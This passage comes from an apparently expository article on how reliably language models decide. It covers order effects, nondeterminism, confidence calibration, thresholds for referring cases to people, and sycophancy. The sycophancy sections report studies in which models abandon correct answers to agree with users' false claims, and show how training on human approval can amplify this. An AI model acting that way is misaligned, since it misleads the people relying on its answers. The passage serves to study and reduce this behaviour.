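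The way they chose the résumés also affects their finding that order mattered more than gender, because it made a strong order effect likely without doing the same for gender. GPT-4o mini chose the candidate in the favoured position in 93.6% of comparisons between two people of the same gender and in 92.8% of those between a man and a woman.

### Where order matters in newer models

Order usually matters most when little else separates the options. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), models had to follow one of two conflicting instructions. The order of the instructions had a small influence in five of six comparisons and a larger one in the sixth, where the models had no strong preference between the two formats.

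Strong models therefore show small order effects on questions with a clear right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 got 98.8% right with the answer choices in their original order and 98.7% after shuffling. Shuffling changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of the leading models' results, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. The small models gained about as many right answers as they lost, so their accuracy barely changed. The paper attributes the changes in their individual results to randomness rather than to a preference for answers in a particular position.

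On matters of taste, a model's answer can depend on the order of the options. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models had to choose, with a single letter, which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the order of the attributes changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, both current models.

Reasoning reduces position bias but doesn't eliminate it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports weaker effects on multiple-choice questions in larger models and when models work through examples step by step. But in *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared original machine-learning research with a version containing a planted flaw, and they often preferred the original only when the two were shown in a particular order. Another model checked the reasons given for those correct choices and judged that the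 more capable models had caught the flaw in over 86% of them. These models were mostly not choosing correctly by luck, yet they preferred the flawed version when the order was reversed.

### Wording and language

A model can favor the first or last option listed depending on how it is asked to answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini favored the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely, but the last-listed option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. Most of the paper's other checks on order and labels showed little or no effect, so researchers can't assume that one model's sensitivity applies to others.

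The language of the prompt can also change the answer. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same problems in English, Hebrew and Russian, and compared 1,521 model answers with 507 human ones. The models did better than people on a deductive task with fixed rules. On tasks that tend to trigger a mental shortcut, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, they made errors similar to people's. These patterns varied by language and model. The correct solution to a reasoning problem doesn't depend on the language, so if a model's answers in two languages conflict, at least one is wrong.

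Matters of taste are harder to judge. Yin and colleagues repeated their colour test with GPT-4o mini in Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. The model still favoured the first of two good options and the second of two weak ones, but its colour preferences changed. At temperature 0, it preferred Frosted Cyan to Transparent Ice Blue in English and the reverse in Hebrew. In Chinese, it chose whichever came first. The language may be a clue to where the child lives and what people there like, so a different answer could be reasonable. An employer who submits the same two résumés in two languages has no such reason to expect a different choice.

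### How much models and people vary

Many answers hardly vary. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 82.7% of the combinations of question and model produced the same answer in all 33 runs, even though 12 of the runs used the opposite order.

People vary more than models in tasks with repeated decisions. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had three models act as sellers in an auction. In each of 60 rounds, the seller set a reserve price (the lowest price at which the item could sell) from 0 to 100. Each model played 40 sellers, with personal details taken from real participants, and the researchers compared these sellers with 40 people.

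| Seller | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

Feng and colleagues also measured how much each seller's own prices varied, to separate changes within one person from differences between people. Three-quarters of the people varied their prices at least as much as someone who uses four prices equally often. The simulated sellers rarely varied theirs more than someone who uses two or three equally often. Results from repeats of the whole experiment correlated above 0.99, and temperatures from 0 to 1 made little difference.

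Even with 40 different personal profiles, the models' prices varied less than people's. When the researchers showed each model 30 rounds of one person's prices and asked it to continue in the same way, the variety roughly doubled but stayed below the human level. Repeated runs of a model are therefore a poor substitute for a sample of people. The steadier prices did not, however, reduce the models' profits.

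When two committees at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers, they disagreed about accepting 25.9% of them in 2014 and 23% in 2021. *APRES* (2026) reports that model reviewers usually disagreed less than that, especially when they came from the same model family. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model's repeated comparisons of the same answers at temperature 1 agreed 86% of the time, while earlier studies found agreement of 66% and 81% between people. Agreement between different models is fairer to compare with those human figures, and it fell between them at 76%.

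### Why temperature 0 still varies

As Hydari and Iqbal noted, the other requests in a batch can shift a model's scores slightly, even at temperature 0. The size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order can affect the rounded total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and would get 1,000 again after adding another 4. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,008 to 1,010.

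For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". One early difference can change all the text after it, and a decision that follows a page of written reasoning has many more points at which runs can differ than a one-letter answer does.

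Answers can still differ when requests are sent one at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) attributes some of these differences to caching, in which the server reuses calculations from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Numerical differences again matter mainly in near-ties. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they have a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

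Engineers can make the server add numbers in the same order however many requests it handles. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test processing time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown of about 34%. Customers of commercial models may not have these options. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept only the default temperature, and temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Even a perfectly repeatable system would still have order effects.

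### What the remedies cost and what they miss

The most direct remedy for an order effect is to average over all possible orders. Two options have two orders, three have six and four have 24, so the number of runs needed rises quickly. Using one random order per decision takes fewer runs, but it only randomises which option benefits. At temperature 0, even testing both orders of two options may produce only a tie, as the worked example showed.

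Yin and colleagues therefore recommend many runs at a higher temperature, with each order used equally often. In the worked example, 100 runs would put the average at 65% with a margin of about 8 points, enough to rule out a tie. With 20 runs, the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to rule one out. Two runs at temperature 0 are enough to detect most order-sensitive cases, so a company could reserve the extra runs, or a human reviewer, for those cases.

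Averaging a model's answers over different orders of the options doesn't remove biases unrelated to order. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, even though the researchers balanced the order and the résumés attached to each name.

A majority vote over repeated runs reduces random error but requires one extra call per vote. If a model is right in 70% of runs and the runs are independent, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time. If it is right in only 40%, voting lowers that to 32%. Voting can also enlarge an order effect if every run lists the options in the same order. In the worked example, a majority of five picks A 99% of the time when A comes first and 32% when it comes second, a gap of 67 points compared with 50 without voting.

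Scoring each option in its own prompt needs only one call per option, and no option can benefit from being listed first. But the model can't compare the options directly, and coarse scores often tie. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), models rated job candidates one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5 and often gave both candidates in a pair the same rating. When the ratings differed, the models preferred candidates whose negative traits came first in the description, so the order of traits affected the result even though the order of candidates no longer could.

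Developers can also design a model without the order effect. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes tests of specialised models that choose from a fixed set of answers. One, Von, never changed its choice when the options swapped places, which the paper attributes to the way it relates the parts of the prompt to one another. Another, Laya, changed 22% to 33% of its choices. Using this remedy means replacing the model, and it fixes only the response to order.

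A fixed rubric replaces one broad judgement with a list of narrow ones, such as whether a nurse has a valid licence and whether they have two years of hospital experience. Someone has to write the list, and the model may need a separate call for each item. Answers to narrow questions still vary somewhat. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a language model gave consistent answers on 71 of 82 such judgements. Over five passes judging chemistry answers, Jev, a specialised model, changed its verdict on about 3% of judgements, always where its estimated probability was near 50%.

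The rubric can't correct for anything it leaves out. If it omits the licence requirement, every run may choose the same unlicensed nurse. Adding a different kind of judge may not catch the model's mistakes either, because the specialised and general models in that comparison tended to be wrong on the same cases.

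## How well models know when they may be wrong

Averaging and voting remove some of the errors in a model's choices. The remaining errors would do less harm if the model flagged the answers most likely to be wrong. To do this, it has to estimate how likely it is to be right, and act on a low estimate by abstaining, asking for more information or choosing a safer option. A model that handles insurance claims could have one of these abilities without the other. It might estimate a 55% chance that a claim is valid and pay it anyway, or it might hold back every claim it doubts but misjudge which claims it is likely to get wrong.

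### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated at 80% confidence if about 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

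The Brier score reflects both:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that says 50% every time scores 0.25. A model gets its best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time can expect 0.21 if it always says 70% and 0.30 if it always says 100%.

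In this example, three imaginary models give the same five answers but state different confidence.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 2, right | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 3, right | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 4, wrong | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| 5, wrong | 60% | 20% | 99% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 |

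Model A is perfectly calibrated, since its stated confidence is 60% and 60% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't show which two answers are wrong. Model C, based on an example from Servajean and Servajean, is very overconfident and has the worst Brier score, but anyone who knew how its confidence relates to its accuracy could identify both errors.

Many studies also report expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. Model A's calibration error is zero, so this measure alone would make it look ideal.

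### The metacognition study

Discrimination scores are hard to compare across tasks, because an easier task usually produces a higher score. Servajean and Servajean address this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a bias towards one answer from the ability to tell two things apart. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without reasoning, and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each answer, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences.

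The basic measure of skill is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

In the speech-or-writing task, for example, H could be the share of written sentences that the model calls written, and F the share of spoken sentences that it wrongly calls written. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With H at 84% and F at 16%, d′ is about 2.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the model's actual d′. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information available from the original judgement. The table gives each M-ratio, with the ordinary discrimination score in brackets.

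| Model | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.83 (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.71 (0.57) |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.90 (0.85) | 0.77 (0.67) | 0.69 (0.55) |

GPT-5's discrimination falls from 0.87 to 0.73 between the first two tasks, but its M-ratio barely changes. The second task was harder, but GPT-5 was about as good at judging its own answers. A decent M-ratio doesn't guarantee useful ratings. Mistral's ratio for the missing "the" is 0.69, but its ratings were barely better than chance because the model was poor at the task itself and so had little information to base them on.

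The second experiment tested whether the models changed their decisions when the costs of error changed. Some prompts warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. The measure was the decision criterion:

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

If H falls to 69% and F to 7%, d′ is still about 2 but c rises from 0 to 0.5. The model tells the two cases apart as well as before but needs more evidence before it answers "written".

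GPT-5's criterion shifted the most. On the positive-or-negative task it was 0.25 without a warning, and −0.63 or 0.93 depending on which answer the prompt called risky. If the model's skill stayed at the level measured in the first experiment, the shift to −0.63 would cut wrong uses of the risky answer from about 9% of the relevant cases to 1%, and raise the opposite error from 3% to 16%. In all nine combinations of model and task, the criterion differed between the two warnings in the direction that avoids the risky answer. Some shifts were small, such as DeepSeek's move from 0.14 to 0.31 on the same task. The experiment tested the direction of the shifts, but not whether their size suited the seriousness of the error.

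### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for the percentage chance that its answer is right, which works with any model and takes little extra computation. A second way is to read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and a third is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another. Users normally see only the text, so they act on the stated percentage.

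Word probabilities can be very informative once researchers correct them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o four-option factual questions. Its raw probabilities were far too extreme, and the best correction was to divide all the scores by 4.1. Between two options, that turns 99% into about 75%. The corrected probabilities had a discrimination of 0.90, better than the model's stated confidence. But most providers of leading models don't release these probabilities, and when a model reasons before answering, the probabilities describe only the final step.

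Some methods combine a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that uses the probabilities of the digits the model could write when stating its confidence. If the model has a 60% probability of writing 0.8-something and a 40% probability of writing 0.9-something, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.89. Training a model to state its confidence more accurately also improved this estimate, cutting its Brier score from 0.31 to 0.23 on questions unlike those in the training data.

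Measuring how often repeated runs agree requires no special access to the model, but ten runs take ten times as much compute, and long programs or sequences of actions are hard to compare. Most runs can also agree on a wrong answer, for example when an order effect pushes them all the same way.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the model's record instead. The method finds 50 past tasks that resemble the current one and on which the model stated a similar confidence, then calculates the share it got right. If the model states 90% confidence but got 30 of those 50 tasks right, the result is 60%. The model also reads summaries of the past tasks and gives a new confidence estimate, which the method averages with the success rate. In 23 of 24 comparisons, with models including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method distinguished successes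 from failures at least as well as measuring agreement across ten runs. When agents abstained on the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence, their success rate on the rest rose by up to 8.7 points. The method requires someone to grade the past tasks.

### Figures for recent models

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions are about facts a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. One volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with a minute for each.

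| Respondent | Right answers | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 that random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would get. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered nearly the same share of questions correctly, but Opus 4.5 had twice the calibration error. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated, but its Brier score differs from Claude Opus 4.6's by much less than scores vary between runs.

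How closely newer models' stated confidence matches their accuracy varies widely by task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence of about 98% but an accuracy of about 82%, while Claude Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 14.9% and an accuracy of 16.9%. Gemini 4 Argon was overconfident, with 22.3% confidence and 14.8% accuracy, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was more so, with 43% confidence and 5% accuracy.

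GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was very overconfident about which open problems in mathematics it could solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed those already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance was 61.7%, but it settled only nine of the 87 (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

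Part of that gap comes from the way the model chose the problems. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a list of problems with high estimates will include many it overrated. The confidence figures still helped rank the problems, with a discrimination of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The strength of that ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

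### When to hand a case to a person

Suppose a wrong decision costs $10 and referring the case to a person costs $1. If the model's chance of error is e, deciding costs $10 × e on average. That exceeds $1 when e is above 10%, so the model should refer every case in which its confidence is below 90%. In general, the model should refer a case when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error.

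This assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong in 5% of referred cases, the average loss per referral rises by 0.5 and the threshold rises to 15%.

Overconfidence can make the rule worse than referring every case. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's figures from the audit, 98% stated confidence and 82% accuracy, would report a 2% chance of error and decide nearly every case itself. Its real error rate of 18% would produce an average loss of 1.8 per case, compared with 1 for referring everything. Underconfidence also causes losses, because the model refers cases it could have handled, but each unnecessary referral adds a loss of at most 1.

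The three imaginary models show how much discrimination matters. Model A is 60% confident in every answer, so it refers all five cases, for a total penalty of 5. Model B decides only the first case, gets it right and refers the other four, for a penalty of 4. Model C refers nothing and makes two errors, for a penalty of 20. But if its operator learned from past cases to refer anything below 100%, Model C would refer only the two wrong answers, for a penalty of 2. Changing the threshold wouldn't help Model A, because all its answers have the same confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) similarly found that models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions they were surest of.

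Average calibration error is a poor guide to whether the rule will work, because the rule depends on calibration near the threshold. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an average error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on a proof task. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini. If Gemini's error there were due to overconfidence, it would exceed the 10% allowance by itself.

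The same arithmetic can be used to choose a model's settings. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) calculates a total penalty for a model that judges other models' answers. The total is the model's rate of wrong decisions plus its abstention rate multiplied by the penalty for an abstention, with the penalty for an error set at 1. Lowering a Qwen model's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its rate of wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points and raised its abstention rate by 14.7 points. This change lowers the total as long as the penalty for an abstention is less than about 87% of the penalty for an error, although the statistical evidence is firm only below 16.5%. A referral with a penalty of 10% is within the range where the evidence is firm.

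### Whether models apply such a rule themselves

Kumaran and colleagues found that models act on their confidence. When GPT-4o could decline to answer, it declined 56.6% of 1,000 questions. Its confidence, measured beforehand, predicted which questions it would decline far better than their difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. To test whether confidence affects the decision to answer, the researchers added patterns associated with high or low confidence to the internal calculations of Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence one.

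However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence efficiently. It declined to answer more than half the questions, but this raised its accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence had a discrimination of 0.90, so its accuracy should have been above 80% if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those it was most confident about.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, provides contrary evidence. The researchers offered ten models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 90%, the same as in the referral example. The models almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because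 the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. The table shows results from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Model's own decisions | Threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
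| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The improvement shows how much the models lost by failing to act on their own confidence. The remaining loss comes from overconfidence. Even with the threshold applied, all ten models scored below zero, which is the score a model would get by abstaining on every question.

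The prompts may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that some questions might have no right answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Wang and colleagues asked for the model's "best answer", which encourages it to answer, and kept that phrase even in a version that told the model to abstain if it was not confident enough. Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model abstains. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, it abstained less than 5% of the time for thresholds under 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

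Newer systems still answer when they should abstain. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on matching legal questions to court holdings, with "none" as a possible answer. When the right holding was missing, most models still picked one. Among specialised decision models, Jev did so on 30.1% of questions and GPT-6 Luna Decisions on 60.8%, the lowest and highest rates. But Jev also abstained on 26.2% of the questions that did have a right answer, compared with under 8% for every general language model.

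The specialised models return a probability for "none", so an operator can set the threshold according to how serious wrong answers and needless referrals are. The general models in the test gave only an answer, so the operator can't adjust that balance. A company using a general model can also ask it for a confidence figure, check that figure against graded cases from the same kind of work, and have ordinary software apply a threshold.

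## How a model's choices change when a person takes part

A user's opinion can change a model's answer even when the opinion contains no useful information. Suppose an accountant asks a model which of two tax treatments applies, and the model correctly picks A. If she had added "I think it's B", the same model might have picked B. A model's tendency to agree with its user rather than answer accurately is called sycophancy.

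Some of these changes are improvements. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses "progressive" sycophancy for a wrong answer that becomes right after the user states a belief, and "regressive" sycophancy for a right answer that becomes wrong. A right answer can also become an uncertain one, which a simple count of errors would not include.

The correctness of the new answer is an imperfect test of whether the change was justified, because a guess can be lucky and good evidence can mislead. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for judging a change by the support the model had for it at the time. Bayes' rule gives the ideal update. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives A an 80% chance and B 20%, so the odds for A are 4 to 1. The user says B. If such users are right 70% of the time, and their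 errors are unrelated to the model's, the odds become 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, and the model should keep A but with less confidence. If such users are right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.44 to 1, and the model should switch to B. In most conversations, however, the model has little idea how reliable the user is.

### Who makes the claim

A user can often change a model's answer just by stating an opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites results from seven model families. The models agreed with the user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%) after a statement such as "I believe the answer is X".

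Shapira and colleagues tested whether the user has any special influence on a model's answers. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. They attributed the claim to the user, to a neutral third party, or to a more credible source such as an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

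The models followed the user more often than the neutral third party, but followed the credible sources far more often than either. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

If models agree in order to please the user, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The false claim shifted answers by a similar amount either way. This suggests that the models were treating the claim as evidence, although a habit of agreement learned in training could also persist when only a grader sees the answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers some support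 for the first explanation. It reports that the user's opinion enters the calculation several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases what it retrieves.

Models that resist users also tend to resist good corrections. In a further comparison, the model had got half of the questions wrong, and for those the suggestion was the right answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 21%. When a reliable source made the suggestion, the rates were 98% and 27%. A test that used only users' false claims would make Opus 5 look much better, but Opus 5 also rejected most suggestions from reliable sources, including correct ones.

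### Influence and firmness

A model that rarely changes its answers may give the user's claim little weight, or it may have strongly favoured its own answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure the two separately:

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(answer the user names)

push = gap before the claim − gap after the claim

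Suppose a model gives its own answer an 80% probability and the user's 10%. The gap between their log probabilities is log 8, or about 2.1. If the user's claim shifts this gap by 2.2 in favor of the user's answer, that answer moves slightly ahead and the model switches. If the probabilities start at 98% and 0.5%, the gap is about 5.3, and the same shift leaves the model's own answer ahead by about 22 to 1. The model keeps its answer even though the claim had just as much influence.

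Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 versions of models from five open families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, ranging from base models, trained only to predict text, to the released chat models. The later training multiplied the models' leads for their own answers by about two to twenty, but changed accuracy much less. Released models therefore often changed fewer answers than base models when the claim came with the question, even though the claim pushed them no less.

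The base models already gave a professor's claim more weight than a claim from a stranger with a poor record. Across ten pairs of claims that differed in their source or wording, the base and released models agreed on which claim was stronger in 196 of 200 cases. But part of a claim's effect has nothing to do with credibility. Just mentioning that B was one of the listed options had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that B was right.

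Models respond differently when a user disputes an answer they have already given. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

*Not One Belief* (2026) points out that studies usually combine the user's objection with the user's own answer, which makes their effects hard to separate. Yao and colleagues sent them separately. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the chat-trained models switched to X on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence came before the question, they switched on only 12% to 52%. The released OLMo-2 model gave up every one of its firmest answers, which can't be explained by the slight extra evidence a user may offer by disagreeing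 after reading the model's answer. Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so chat training doesn't have to produce this result. The models were small and answered with a single letter, and the study does not cover models that reason first.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Many developers train models on human approval. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and further training makes high-reward responses more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the last step:

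new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

Here k sets how strongly training favours responses with higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its responses, and agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting the user. At k = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, from 0.25 to 0.68, which raises the share of responses that agree to 40%. At k = 2, the share reaches 65%. If correcting the user earned 1 point more instead, the share at k = 1 would fall to 8%. Training on approval can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which response the reward favours.

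To test whether agreement or correction earns more reward in practice, the researchers took questions in which the user holds a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

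*Not One Belief* cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues that traced sycophancy partly to human raters' preference for responses that agree with them. But training on those preferences is unlikely to be the whole cause. In Tülu-3, one of the model families that Yao and colleagues tested, the model gave in to objections most after it had learned to imitate example responses, and training on preferences then reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, the problem grew at every stage of training.

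### What has reduced it

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would cancel the advantage and keep the share at 20%. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents an increase, but they did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several responses. The method must reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when the user only implies a belief. Wei and colleagues, also cited in *Not One Belief*, reduced sycophancy by training models on simple artificial examples.

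Remedies for sycophancy can also make a model resist justified corrections. In the study of in-context updating, system prompts warning against sycophancy made models follow both users and reliable sources less. Across the leading models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. The researchers then took two small open models and set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models' general abilities barely changed and they gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer useful corrections from experts and tools. Developers therefore have to check that a remedy reduces unjustified changes while preserving justified ones.

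### Relying on a partner who makes mistakes

Working with someone also means deciding when to rely on their work, when to check it and when to help. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios, each with three of these decisions in a row. Every scenario gives the partner's chances of success and the cost of each action, so they could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost, including its effect on later decisions.

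In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs. The first and last are type X, and the second is type Y. For each job, the model can delegate to the partner at no charge or pay for a backup that guarantees success. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. A partner who is good at X succeeds at it 90% of the time, and one who isn't succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's skill at X. Failure on the last job costs 12, and the backup for that job costs 3.5.

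If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. Allowing for the software change lowers it to 72.5%, which gives a 73.5% chance of success on the last job. Delegating then has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265, or 3.18, so the model should delegate rather than buy the backup. If the first job fails, the expected cost of delegating is 5.88, and the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job doesn't affect this choice, because skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

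The researchers also wrote 36 pairs of histories to test whether models change their choice when the evidence warrants it and keep it otherwise. This table shows how often each model changed or kept its choice correctly, and how often both choices were also the best available. The needless tests come from 32 scenarios in which checking a partner wasn't worthwhile.

| Model | All three decisions best | Changed or kept choice correctly (of 36) | Both choices best (of 36) | Needless tests (of 32) |
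|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 | 21 |
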